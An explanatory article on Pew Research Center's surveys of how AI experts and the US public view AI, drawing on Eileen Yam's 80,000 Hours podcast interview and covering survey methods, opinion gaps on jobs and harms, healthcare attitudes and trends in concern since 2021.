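# Eileen Yam on the gap between public and expert opinion on AI

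## Eileen Yam's role at Pew and how the surveys were made

Eileen Yam directs science and society research at Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, DC. Her department studies how Americans see new scientific developments, and several of its recent reports concern artificial intelligence (AI). In 2024 Pew asked a sample of US adults and about a thousand people who work on or study AI many of the same questions about the technology. It found the experts far more hopeful than the public. Yam discussed that gap at length on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025.

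Before joining Pew, Yam spent two decades doing social and public health research in more than 20 countries for employers including the Population Council and the research firm Mathematica, according to her Pew Research Center biography. She worked on opinion surveys, programme evaluations and studies of how to introduce new health products. She holds a doctorate from the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health.

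Pew takes no policy positions, and most of its money comes from its parent body, The Pew Charitable Trusts. Yam keeps to that neutrality in public and does not say how anyone should regulate AI. She told 80,000 Hours "I don't have a crystal ball" about whether the US is heading for a techlash, a public backlash against technology or the companies that make it. She mostly interprets survey data, with some guesses about why people answered as they did.

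Pew Research Center credits Yam as a member of the wider research team for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), the report that compared the public with experts, but she is not a named author. Its five primary researchers were Colleen McClain, Brian Kennedy, Jeffrey Gottfried, Monica Anderson and Giancarlo Pasquini. Yam is second of the five names on the cover of *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, September 2025), which is based on a survey of the public only, and Pew Research Center lists her first in its primary research team.

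In 2026 her AI work turned to medicine. She was third author of an August report, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), and first author of a short article published the same day, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026). She also led the October report, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare, but Want Humans Making Final Calls* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026).

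80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a long-form interview podcast, much of it about AI. Its host Rob Wiblin recorded the conversation with Yam on 25 September 2025, according to his post about the episode, and the podcast released it on 20 November. They discussed Pew's April and September 2025 reports and a third on AI in the workplace. Wiblin said that he and almost everyone he talks to about AI are "completely out of touch" with the public. Yam was milder, calling the experts' optimism "really striking" compared with the public's, but she said she had not come away from the research thinking it was "all doom and gloom".

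### Sampling the public

Pew surveys the public about AI through the American Trends Panel, a group of US adults who have agreed to take surveys regularly. To recruit them, Pew picks addresses at random from a US Postal Service list that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It writes to each household and asks for the adult whose birthday comes next, so that the person most eager to take surveys can't simply volunteer. The panel is therefore a probability sample, meaning that people are invited by chance and nearly every adult has a known chance of selection.

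Each survey then goes to some or all of the panel. For the comparison with experts, Pew and its fieldwork contractor SSRS invited 5,961 members, and 5,410 answered between 12 and 18 August 2024, 215 of them by telephone and the rest online. Pew invited every Hispanic man, non-Hispanic Black man and non-Hispanic Asian adult on the panel to get more precise estimates for those groups, then weighted their answers down to match their share of the population.

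Weighting does that scaling. If a group makes up 10% of US adults but only 5% of respondents, each of its members has to count double. Pew does this in stages:

1. Each panel member gets a base weight that reflects their chance of recruitment in the first place.
2. Pew adjusts the weights until the panel matches known figures for the population, such as age, education, race, region, party, religion and how often people use the internet. Most of the figures come from government surveys.
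3. If only part of the panel received an invitation, Pew corrects for that too.
4. It repeats the matching on the people who completed the survey, and trims the most extreme weights so that no handful of respondents can swing a result.

The response rate for that August survey was 91%, but this describes only the last step. About 11% of the people Pew approached answered the recruitment survey, 73% of those it then invited agreed to join the panel, and 40% of the joiners were still active in August 2024. Multiplying all four rates gives a cumulative response rate of about 3%. Weighting corrects for this only to the extent that people who answer surveys think like people of the same age, education, party and so on who don't. Pew's margin of error of 1.6 percentage points covers random sampling error, but not the possibility that this assumption is wrong. Still, the method is about as good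 as US polling gets, and Yam's description of it as "pretty gold standard" seems fair.

Kennedy and colleagues used the same panel to survey 5,023 adults on 9–15 June 2025, and Yam and colleagues used it to survey 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026.

### Finding the experts

These methods don't work for AI experts, because nobody keeps a list of them to sample from. McClain and colleagues therefore built one. With outside advice, they chose 21 AI-related conferences from 2023 and 2024 and compiled the names of everyone who had presented or published at them. The conferences included the large academic meetings NeurIPS and AAAI, trade events such as the AI Summit New York, and a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Brian Kennedy explained in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that the team worried about missing women and Black and Hispanic researchers, who are scarce in computing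 jobs. So the team added the affinity groups that meet alongside NeurIPS, including Women in ML and Black in AI.

After removing people who lived abroad, the researchers had 8,377 names. They found email addresses for 7,933 and wrote to all of them. The survey began by asking whether the person's work or research relates to AI, machine learning or a related field, and whether they live in the United States. Those questions ruled out 29 people, and 1,013 others finished the survey. Pew reports a response rate of 12%, counting the people whose email addresses it never found. On the podcast Yam said that Pew "invited 1,000 of them", which must be a slip, since about 1,000 people answered and Pew invited nearly eight times that number.

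The expert survey ran from 14 August to 31 October 2024. The first 600 invitations brought in very few completed surveys, so the team stopped, waited for the academic year to begin and rewrote the invitation. In September it tested a $25 gift card by offering it to a random half of 400 people, then offered it to everyone. The main mailing went out on 3 October, so most experts probably answered that month.

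Pew didn't weight the expert results because there is no census of AI experts to weight them to. Strictly speaking, the percentages describe only the 1,013 people who answered, as Kennedy said in the Q&A. Pew reports a margin of error of 3.1 points for them, but that measures the chance error of a random draw and doesn't account for the possibility that enthusiasts were more likely to reply. Some results also come from only about half the sample. For instance, 529 experts judged AI's effect on the economy and on medical care, while the other 484 judged its effect on how people do their jobs.

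Pew then interviewed 30 of the respondents by video between 18 October and 26 November 2024, for about half an hour each. To get a varied group, it chose 15 men, 14 women and one person who described their gender another way, with seven or eight people from each of four racial and ethnic groups. The expert quotations in the report come from these interviews. Black experts gave seven of the 30 interviews but made up only 2% of the survey sample, so the quotations can't be used to judge how common a view was.

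### Who the experts were

Most respondents were young and worked in academia. McClain and colleagues report that 79% were under 45, 40% were students, 66% worked at a college or university, and 21% worked at a private company. Yam said the sample was young because graduate students write many of the papers at such conferences, and added that AI doesn't have many people in their seventies anyway. Both explanations are plausible, but the data can't show whether the field is young or the sample missed its senior people.

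Most of the experts in Pew's sample were university researchers, some of them specialists in ethics or policy, and Pew did not report how many worked at the companies that build the leading models. The sample therefore does not really support Wiblin's post, which contrasts the public with "Silicon Valley" and with the experts "building these systems".

The experts were also judging their own field. Yam raised this when she discussed whether people expect AI to benefit them personally, and she agreed with Wiblin that someone who expected harm might have stayed out of the field or left it. The experts may still be right, since they may also know more, but their optimism may come partly from their stake in the field.

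Pew's own breakdowns make it possible to test some of these worries. The table uses McClain and colleagues' survey from August–October 2024 to show each group's share of the expert sample and the percentage of that group who expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

| Experts | Share of sample | Positive about AI's effect on the US |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 56% |
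| Men | 74% | 63% |
| Women | 21% | 36% |
| Aged 18–29 | 40% | 57% |
| Aged 30–44 | 39% | 56% |
| Aged 45 and over | 15% | 54% |
| At a college or university | 66% | 55% |
| At a private company | 21% | 63% |

Age hardly matters on this question, so sampling more senior people would probably have given much the same result. Sampling more company employees would have given a slightly more optimistic one.

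Gender matters a good deal. Suppose the sample contained only men and women, and call the share of men *m*. The overall figure is then an average of the two groups:

63*m* + 36(1 − *m*) = 56

This gives *m* = 20/27, or about 74%, which is the share of men that Pew lists in its appendix. The match is a little lucky, because women were 21% of the sample rather than 26% (some respondents gave another answer or none), but rounding in the percentages can easily account for the difference. If *m* were one half, as in the general population, the positive share would fall from 56% to 49.5%. Among the public it was 17% in August 2024, so an even split of men and women among the experts would have narrowed the opinion gap from 39 percentage points to about 33. The preponderance of men therefore accounts for a small part of the gap. Comparing only women supports the same conclusion, since 36% of the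 women among the experts were positive, against 12% of women in the public.

Reweighting cannot correct for the experts who never replied. But if 12% of the experts on Pew's list answered and 56% of those were positive, then only about 12% of the others could be positive for the whole list to be as pessimistic as the public. That would be a lower share than among the public, which is hard to believe, so the direction of the gap looks reliable, though its exact size is much less certain.

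### Wording the questions, and whether it is too soon to ask them

A survey of the public has to make sense to people who rarely think about AI. Yam told 80,000 Hours that she has in mind a retired aunt who has not used a computer at work for at least a decade and would need even "patterns in data" explained. Pew therefore asks about broad attitudes and avoids terms like "algorithmic bias". It defines AI in one sentence, as something "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures. Yam prefers this to the seven-line definitions she has seen elsewhere, which tire people out before the first question. Pew also reverses the order of the answers for some respondents, so that no option benefits from always coming first.

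Because the survey questions are short, people may interpret them differently. Pew mostly accepts this and wants to know what comes to mind for respondents. When Wiblin heard a question about AI judging whether two people could fall in love, he thought of dating apps and matching algorithms. Yam replied that many respondents would not, and that his reading was typical of an expert. Asking for people's first thoughts is a reasonable way to study attitudes, but it makes comparing two groups harder, because part of a gap between experts and the public could come from understanding the words differently.

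Many of the questions also offer "not sure" as an answer. Yam said that without it, people who have never thought about a subject have no answer that fits. In August 2024, 33% of the public chose it when Pew asked whether AI was more likely to harm or benefit them personally, compared with 9% of the experts later that year. Pew's best-known measure, the concern question, asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It does not offer "not sure", so some of the people in the "equally" group may have no view.

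Wiblin opened the interview by objecting that polling on AI is premature because most people have not thought much about it or used it much, so a poll cannot measure what they believe. Yam replied that the debate over AI mainly involves industry leaders, policymakers and other insiders, whereas about half of American adults have no college degree. Whether those adults trust AI affects what legislators take up, she said, and companies also have reasons to want to know. She also argued that tracking change requires an early baseline. Pew can describe the spread of the internet because it was asking about it in the 1990s, when around 40% of adults were online. By June 2025, 95% of adults had already heard at least a little about AI.

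The last of these points is the weakest. Kennedy and colleagues found that 48% had heard only "a little", and those people may never have formed an opinion. The argument for a baseline is much stronger because it does not require settled views. A poll can accurately record that a third of the public is undecided, and Yam treats that third much as a political pollster treats undecided voters, as people whose views could still change with events. The objection does apply to using the 2024 answers to predict how the public will react once AI has changed their work or their children's schooling, but Yam declined to make that prediction.

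## Where AI experts and the public differ and agree on AI's effects

The widest gaps between AI experts and the public are about work and money. In 2024 McClain and colleagues asked both groups whether AI's effect on different parts of American life over the next 20 years would be positive, negative or an equal mix of the two. For every figure from this comparison, the public answered in August and the experts between August and October. The table gives the share of each group that expected a very or somewhat positive effect, and the opinion gap, the difference between those shares in percentage points.

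| AI's effect on … | Experts | Public | Opinion gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US as a whole | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
| The economy | 69% | 21% | 48 |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 |
| School education | 61% | 24% | 37 |
| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% | 28 |
| The news people get | 18% | 10% | 8 |
| Elections | 11% | 9% | 2 |

Few members of the public were hopeful about AI, but many of the rest were unsure or had mixed expectations. Among the public, 35% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country as a whole, compared with 15% of experts. Another 33% of the public expected an equal mix of positive and negative effects, and 16% weren't sure. Medical care is the one area where the public leaned clearly towards optimism, with about 19% expecting harm.

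The gap is just as wide on questions about people's own lives. Among experts, 76% thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them, compared with 24% of the public. While 47% of experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned about AI, 38% of each group were equally excited and concerned.

The two groups differ most on productivity. Pew found that 74% of experts and 17% of the public thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make humans more productive. Including those who answered "somewhat likely" raises these shares to about 93% and 42%. Experts were less optimistic that AI would make humans happier. Only 22% thought this extremely or very likely, compared with 6% of the public, and 35% of experts thought it unlikely.

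The gap is smaller on whether AI will cause "major harm to humans", which 20% of experts and 35% of the public thought extremely or very likely. Pew's headline figures leave out the 30% of experts and 32% of the public who chose "somewhat likely". With them included, half of the experts and two-thirds of the public thought major harm at least somewhat likely. Including them widens the gap only from 15 points to 17, but it makes the experts look much less relaxed, even though most of them expected AI to be good for the country.

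### Jobs

Most of the public (64%) expected AI to reduce the total number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. Only 5% of the public expected more jobs, compared with 19% of experts, and a third of experts expected little difference. Among the public, 56% were extremely or very concerned about job loss, compared with 25% of experts.

Much of this disagreement disappeared when Pew asked about particular occupations. In both groups, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and the shares were nearly identical for journalists (60% of experts, 59% of the public) and software engineers (50% and 48%). The public was more likely to expect fewer jobs for teachers (31% of experts, 43% of the public) and doctors (18% and 28%), while experts were more likely to expect fewer for lawyers (38% and 23%).

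Truck drivers are the exception, with 62% of experts but only 33% of the public expecting fewer jobs. Experts are probably more pessimistic here because they have a higher opinion of what AI can do. In the same surveys, 51% of experts but only 19% of the public thought that AI could already drive people around better than someone who does it for a living.

Pew asked about ten occupations. Averaged across them, the share expecting fewer jobs is about 45% among both experts and the public, which is surprising given the 25-point gap on employment as a whole. Excluding people who weren't sure raises the averages to roughly 48% for experts and 55% for the public. The ten occupations are not a representative sample of the labour market, so these averages are weak evidence. But they suggest that the two groups disagree less about which jobs AI will remove than about whether other jobs will replace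 them.

### Worries that both groups share

Experts were at least as concerned as the public about inaccurate information from AI, with 70% of experts and 66% of the public extremely or very concerned. In both groups, 55% were this concerned about bias in decisions made by AI. Few people in either group expected AI to be good for the news or for elections. Experts were more pessimistic about elections, with 61% expecting a negative effect, compared with 50% of the public. The two groups also gave similar answers on regulation and on wanting more personal control over AI.

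The public and the experts agreed only partly on harms. The public was more concerned than the experts about AI weakening connections between people (57% against 37%) and about people using it to impersonate others (about 78% against 65%), though majorities of both groups were highly concerned about impersonation. The groups agreed most about false and misleading information, possibly because it was already a visible problem in 2024, whereas a stronger economy or better schools were predictions people had to take on trust.

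### How much the undecided matter

Because a third of the public was unsure whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, some of the 52-point gap on that question might reflect indecision more than pessimism. One way to check is to leave out the undecided and work out what share of the others expected benefit:

- Experts: 76 / (76 + 15) ≈ 84%
- Public: 24 / (24 + 43) ≈ 36%

The gap falls only from 52 points to 48.

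This calculation assumes that the undecided would split in the same way as everyone else, which may be wrong. But even if all of them came to expect benefit, the public's share would rise only to 57%, still 19 points below the experts' 76%. The undecided are also unlikely to be mostly optimists, because they were most common among women (38%) and people aged 65 and over (45%), and in both groups only about 29% of those who took a side expected to benefit. If the undecided resemble others in these groups, they are slightly more pessimistic than the public as a whole.

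### Other surveys of AI researchers

A larger survey found a similar pattern with different questions. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers around the world who had written papers on AI. The researchers answered in June and July 2024, and about a quarter of those who named a country worked in the United States. For comparison, the team reused questions that the UK's Office for National Statistics had asked the British public in 2023.

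Among the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public. Only 9% of the researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, but 36% of the public did. Yet when both groups picked possible harms from a list, they agreed on the top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

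The comparison is loose because it sets researchers from dozens of countries against the public of one country, surveyed a year earlier. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial difference between the answers of researchers based in Britain and those of the others. The response rate in their survey of researchers was 7.6%, lower than Pew's 12%, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented here too. Even so, two teams that recruited experts in different ways both found a wide gap over benefits and a much narrower one over several harms.

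O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise a survey by Bao and colleagues that grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public. Many experts seem to expect both large benefits and large risks from AI, which fits Pew's finding that half of the experts it surveyed thought major harm at least somewhat likely.

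No one seems to have repeated Pew's expert survey. *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter in the yearly AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), still compares expert and public expectations using the 2024 figures. Its compilers would probably have used a newer survey of the same kind had they known of one. Experts' views may well have shifted since October 2024, so the gap may no longer be the same size.

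### Why the two groups differ

Differences in age and education appear to explain only a small part of why AI experts are more optimistic than the public in Pew's data. The experts were young, but adults under 30 in the public were not much more optimistic than older adults. Only 21% of these younger adults expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 57% of experts under 30. The experts were also more educated, with 86% having done postgraduate study. Yam told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that 43% of postgraduates in the public were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 54% of people with a high school education or less. Among the experts, the figure had been 15%.

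Race matters more because half of the experts were Asian, and Asian adults were the most optimistic racial group in the public, with 31% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country. If the public had the same mix of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people as the experts, about 24% would expect a positive effect instead of 17%, and the gap would narrow from 39 points to about 32. The estimate is rough, partly because Pew's figures for Asian adults cover only English speakers, but most of the gap would remain in any case.

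Yam's explanation starts with experts using AI more and seeing how it helps them. In 2024, 98% of experts had used a chatbot, against 33% of the public. But only 33% of the public who had used chatbots found them extremely or very helpful, compared with 61% of the experts who had. So trying chatbots does not by itself make people enthusiastic about them. Experts may use them more often, use them better, or have work that suits them, such as programming, and Pew did not ask enough questions to separate these explanations. A useful next step would be to compare experts with members of the public who had used a chatbot. McClain and colleagues break down the public's expectations by age, gender and race, but not by chatbot use.

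Yam also pointed out that experts think AI is much more common in daily life than the public does. Nearly 80% of the experts Pew surveyed said that people in the United States interact with AI several times a day or more, while 27% of the public said that they themselves do. Both figures could be right if people use AI without noticing it. Yam mentioned a 2022 survey in which only about three in ten Americans recognised AI in all six of the everyday uses that Pew described. Stanford HAI reports that experts also expect AI to spread faster, forecasting that generative AI will assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, compared with the public's forecast of 10%.

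Yam reasons that people who see AI everywhere have more examples of its usefulness. The surveys show that experts and the public perceive AI's spread differently, but they can't show that this makes experts optimistic. Seeing AI everywhere could just as easily make someone uneasy.

Wiblin put more weight on careers. He said people in the AI industry expect to profit from it, sometimes through "incredibly high salaries". If commercial pay were the main cause, experts at companies should be much more hopeful than those at universities. But the difference was small, with 80% of company experts and 75% of university experts expecting to benefit personally. Even the university figure is 51 points above the public's. However, academics who study AI also have careers that depend on it, so this comparison can't rule out career interest more broadly. A proper test would need people who understand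 AI equally well but have nothing to gain from it. The experts were not always optimistic about their own prospects. Half expected fewer jobs for software engineers, and one told Pew's interviewers that he or she was excited about automating code even though it was "in competition with my job".

The last explanation is that the two groups understood the question differently. Wiblin suggested that experts who hear "major harm" think of catastrophic misuse or of AI escaping human control, while the public also counts lost jobs and weaker relationships. Yam thought this could explain part of the difference. Pew never asked people what they had in mind, so its data can't be used to test the idea. Other evidence gives it limited support. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing about AI most worried them, only 3% named existential risk and 4% named problems of alignment and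 control. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) were more common answers. The typical researcher therefore does not seem preoccupied with AI escaping human control, though someone who worries most about misinformation could still take "major harm" to mean a catastrophe.

More specific questions should leave less room for such misunderstandings. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do, such as "AI creates many jobs". They asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 German adults to each rate 15 of them, chosen at random. On a scale from −100 to +100, the average rating for personal risk was 19 among experts and 35 among the public. The averages for usefulness were 15 and −5, and those for overall value, or how good or bad the development would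 be, were −4 and −20. The public also rated AI destroying humanity or escaping human control as more likely than the experts did, so the public's idea of harm includes catastrophes too.

The expert sample was small and came partly from the researchers' own contacts, and about half of the experts claimed only to be "well-informed" about AI. But the gap remained with the more specific wording, so it is hard to attribute all of it to misunderstanding.

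Brauner and colleagues then estimated how each group combines risk and benefit into an overall judgement. With the ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the equations are:

- Experts: value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

When judging value, experts weighted benefit about three times as heavily as risk, and the public weighted it about twice as heavily. The paper emphasizes this difference, but it explains almost none of the gap in average value. The public gave lower value ratings because it saw more risk and less benefit in the same developments. Putting the public's average ratings for risk (0.347) and benefit (−0.052) into the experts' equation gives −0.20, the same as the public's actual average value rating.

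## What Americans fear and accept, and how concern has changed since 2021

The US public also sees more risk than benefit in AI. When Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025, 57% rated AI's risks for society as high or very high, while 25% rated its benefits that way. Fifteen percent rated both as high, so about 60% of those who saw high benefits also saw high risks, close to the 57% among all adults. Expecting high benefits apparently does little to reduce people's worry about AI.

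People with postgraduate degrees were more likely than people with a high school education or less to see high benefits (33% vs. 20%) and high risks (61% vs. 51%) in AI. The difference on risks is mostly because more of the less educated group weren't sure (17%, compared with 5% of postgraduates).

### The reasons people gave

Pew then asked people an open-ended question about the main reason for their rating. Researchers sorted the replies into categories, and one reply could count in several. The table shows the reasons given by people who rated the risks as high. The source for the job-loss figure is 80,000 Hours, and Wiblin read the figure out during the interview.

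| Reason for seeing high risks (June 2025) | Share of the high-risk group | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened human abilities and connections | 27% | 15% |
| Inaccurate information | 18% | 10% |
| Loss of control of AI | 17% | 10% |
| Misuse, including crime | 11% | 6% |
| Job loss | 9% | 5% |

The last column multiplies each share by 57%, the share of adults who saw high risks. About 15% of adults brought up the most common fear (0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.15).

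Many more people share these fears than mention them unprompted. About 5% of adults volunteered job loss, but 56% had said they were extremely or very concerned about it when Pew asked directly in August 2024. Similarly, 51% said in June 2025 that they were highly concerned about people getting worse at doing things on their own. The written answers are a better guide to what comes to mind first than to how widespread each worry is.

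People who cited weakened abilities mostly meant that AI would make others lazy or less able to think for themselves. One schoolteacher feared that children would hand the hard parts of learning to AI and never experience the struggle. Wiblin said this answer helped him understand the worry. Using AI for hours every day makes him feel more mentally active, but he could imagine a child who had never had to do the work unaided. About a third of the 18% of adults who rated AI's benefits as low also gave weakened abilities as their reason. Those who rated the benefits as high most often mentioned saving time and effort (41%).

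Pew also asked directly what AI would do to four human abilities:

| Effect on people's ability to … (June 2025) | Worse | Better | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think creatively | 53% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Form meaningful relationships | 50% | 5% | 25% | 20% |
| Make difficult decisions | 40% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| Solve problems | 38% | 29% | 15% | 17% |

Yam again thought that undecided people could still form either view. Young adults were the most pessimistic. Of those under 30, 61% expected AI to make people less creative, compared with 42% of those 65 and over.

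People are much more positive about their own experience. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*), 21% thought chatbots helped their own creativity and 11% thought chatbots hurt it. About half of adults used chatbots, so that is roughly 43% and 22% of users. Most users saw no effect on their relationships. Some of the pessimism in Pew's data seems to be about what AI will do to other people, though the two surveys asked different things and people who dislike chatbots tend not to use them. Yam noticed something similar in Pew's earlier work on jobs, where people were more likely to expect AI to threaten other occupations than their own.

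### What people mean by losing control

AI safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean the danger that advanced AI will escape human direction. Pew's respondents meant several things by it. One man in his 60s wrote that society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI", which is a complaint about government. Another wrote that AI had already surpassed human intellect, which one of Yam's colleagues labelled a Terminator scenario. Both kinds of answer count towards the 17%, so the share of all adults who brought up AI escaping control is probably well below 10%.

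Yam told 80,000 Hours that a "notable share" of the written answers mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, films in which machines turn on people. She didn't give a number. She thinks such films primed the public to distrust AI decades before chatbots existed, whereas she couldn't remember any film about a sinister smartphone. This may help explain why people find AI more unsettling than earlier technologies, but not why concern rose when it did, since the films were already old. Some respondents may also have used a famous film as shorthand for a worry they had for other reasons.

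In June 2025, 76% of adults thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether a person or AI had made a picture, video or text, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could. Yam thinks this adds to people's sense of having no control, because they can come across AI without choosing to or even noticing.

### Personal matters and data-heavy tasks

Despite these worries, 73% of adults said in June 2025 that they would let AI help them at least a little with day-to-day tasks, though only 13% would let it help a lot. Yam compared this mood to the motto of her childhood school bus driver, "Get on the bus or be under it." She also mentioned a fear of missing out, but the evidence for that is weaker. Only 21% were highly concerned that people would miss opportunities by being too reluctant to use AI, and 40% had little or no concern.

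Americans' acceptance of AI depends heavily on the task. Kennedy and colleagues asked whether AI should have a big role, a small role or no role in ten areas. Majorities wanted at least a small role for AI in forecasting the weather (74%), searching for financial crimes (70%), finding fraud in benefit claims (70%), developing medicines (66%) and identifying crime suspects (61%). But 73% wanted no role for it in advising people about their faith in God, and 66% wanted none in judging whether two people could fall in love. Opinion was divided on mental health support, where 46% accepted at least a small role and 36% wanted none.

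Yam said her team chose areas that differ in how personal they are and how much depends on getting them right. She thinks the answers show that people accept AI for analysing large amounts of data in science, medicine and finance, but reject it in deeply personal matters. This describes the extremes well, but several areas don't fit. 60% wanted AI to play no role in governing the country and 47% wanted it to play none in selecting juries, though neither is a personal matter. Identifying crime suspects doesn't fit either, because it is very personal for anyone the software wrongly picks out.

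Perhaps people accept AI more readily when it finds something for a human to check than when it makes the judgement. The survey results can't confirm this, because the question left unclear whether AI would advise or decide. Wiblin made the same point about governing, saying he couldn't tell whether people objected to officials using AI at all or only to AI having the final say.

In the same survey, Pew asked how people would react in seven situations where they learned afterwards that AI was involved. Yam and Kennedy (2025) report in *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* that the answers to all seven leaned negative. Yam gave two of the results on the podcast. If people learned that AI had created a song they liked, 38% would think less of it, 3% would like it more and 58% wouldn't change their opinion. If they learned that AI had helped write a candidate's speech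 they liked, 71% would think less of it.

Yam, who spent much of her childhood learning an instrument, was struck by how little people minded the song. She takes the reaction to the speech as another sign that people don't want AI in politics. People may also react differently because they expect a speech to tell them what the candidate thinks, but can enjoy a song no matter who wrote it.

### Human review in healthcare

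Yam complained on the podcast that people tend to argue about whether AI should do a task, when it could instead assist a human who makes the decision. Wiblin took this to mean that Pew had found the public happier with AI assisting doctors than replacing them. Yam corrected him, saying that this was only "where the conversation is", and that it would be a hard question to put to the public.

*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults about eight healthcare tasks. For each task, people could accept AI working alone, accept it only if a human did a final review, or reject it. For translation for patients, 52% wanted human review, 26% would let AI work alone and 12% wanted no AI. About half or more accepted AI analysing or explaining scans and lab results if a human reviewed its work. Support was lowest for deciding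 insurance claims, where 46% wanted no AI and 5% would let it decide alone.

So the difference between assisting and replacing matters to the public, as Yam suspected, but human review is not enough for everyone or for every task. When Pew asked how people would feel if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, 60% said they would be uncomfortable and 30% said they would be comfortable. A doctor who uses AI is still there to supervise it, so a majority seems uneasy even when AI only assists. But the question didn't say who would decide, so some respondents may have imagined the doctor simply following the AI.

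People may also worry about things that checking for errors can't fix. Yam and colleagues found that 47% expected AI to make the relationship between patients and doctors worse, and 10% expected it to make it better. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, reports that in the same survey 51% of adults expected health information to become less private, and 8% expected it to become more private. People were more optimistic about access to care, which 31% expected to improve and 20% expected to get worse.

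The public was evenly split on patients' health, with 37% expecting better outcomes, 36% worse and 26% little difference. Among upper-income adults, 55% expected better outcomes, compared with only 25% of lower-income adults.

### How concern has changed since 2021

Pew has asked the concern question every year since 2021, and McClain and Park (2026) report all the results in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The latest figures come from the same June 2026 survey as the healthcare report.

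| More concerned than excited | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Fourteen points of the 15-point rise in overall concern came between 2022 and 2023. Over that year the share who were equally concerned and excited fell by 10 points, and the share who were more excited fell by 5. The release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 is a likely explanation, but a question asked once a year can't establish the cause. Concern has barely moved since, and the two-point rise between 2025 and 2026 could be sampling error.

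Although the total stayed flat, concern changed considerably within age groups. Among adults under 30 it rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50–64 it fell from 56% to 47%. In 2024 the oldest adults were 20 points more concerned than the youngest, and by 2026 the difference was 4 points. Results for a single age group are less precise than the total, but the margin of error for under-30s was 4.2 points in June 2025 and probably about 5 in the smaller 2026 survey, so their 16-point rise is much too large to be chance.

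Many young people must have changed their minds, because the 16-point rise in concern did not come mainly from different people entering the age group. Only about a sixth of the people aged 18–29 in 2024 had turned 30 by 2026. For turnover alone to produce the rise, nearly everyone who left would have had to be unconcerned and nearly everyone who replaced them concerned.

Young adults' answers to other questions about AI have also become more negative. The share of under-30s who expected AI to worsen patients' health rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in June 2026, while adults aged 65 and over became more hopeful. In February 2026, 48% of under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. Among all adults, 40% expected a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one, while 31% expected a negative effect on themselves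 and 23% a positive one.

Fear of job losses is one likely reason. The share of adults who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, and among under-30s it rose from 61% to 73%. But job fears can't explain the whole pattern, because people aged 50–64 also became slightly more likely to expect job losses (from 69% to 72%) even as their general concern fell.

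### Does using AI make people more worried?

Wiblin noticed that young adults use AI the most and are the most pessimistic about its effect on human abilities. He suggested that exposure might be creating anxiety, which would be bad news for AI companies as use spreads. He also cited Pew's survey of workers, published in February 2025, in which 52% were worried about AI's future effects in the workplace and 32% thought it would mean fewer job opportunities for them personally. Among workers who used AI in their jobs, 42% expected fewer opportunities for themselves, compared with 30% of those who didn't.

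Another explanation for this difference is that people who use AI at work probably tend to have jobs that AI can partly do, so they have more reason to worry whether or not they use it. Wiblin suggested that office workers may see how replaceable they are.

In Pew's broader data, however, people who interacted with AI more often were less concerned. In June 2025, 42% of adults who said they interacted with AI at least several times a day were more concerned than excited, compared with 62% of those who interacted with it less than several times a week. On the same question, people over 65 were the most worried age group that year, at 56%, although Wiblin thought they were mostly undecided.

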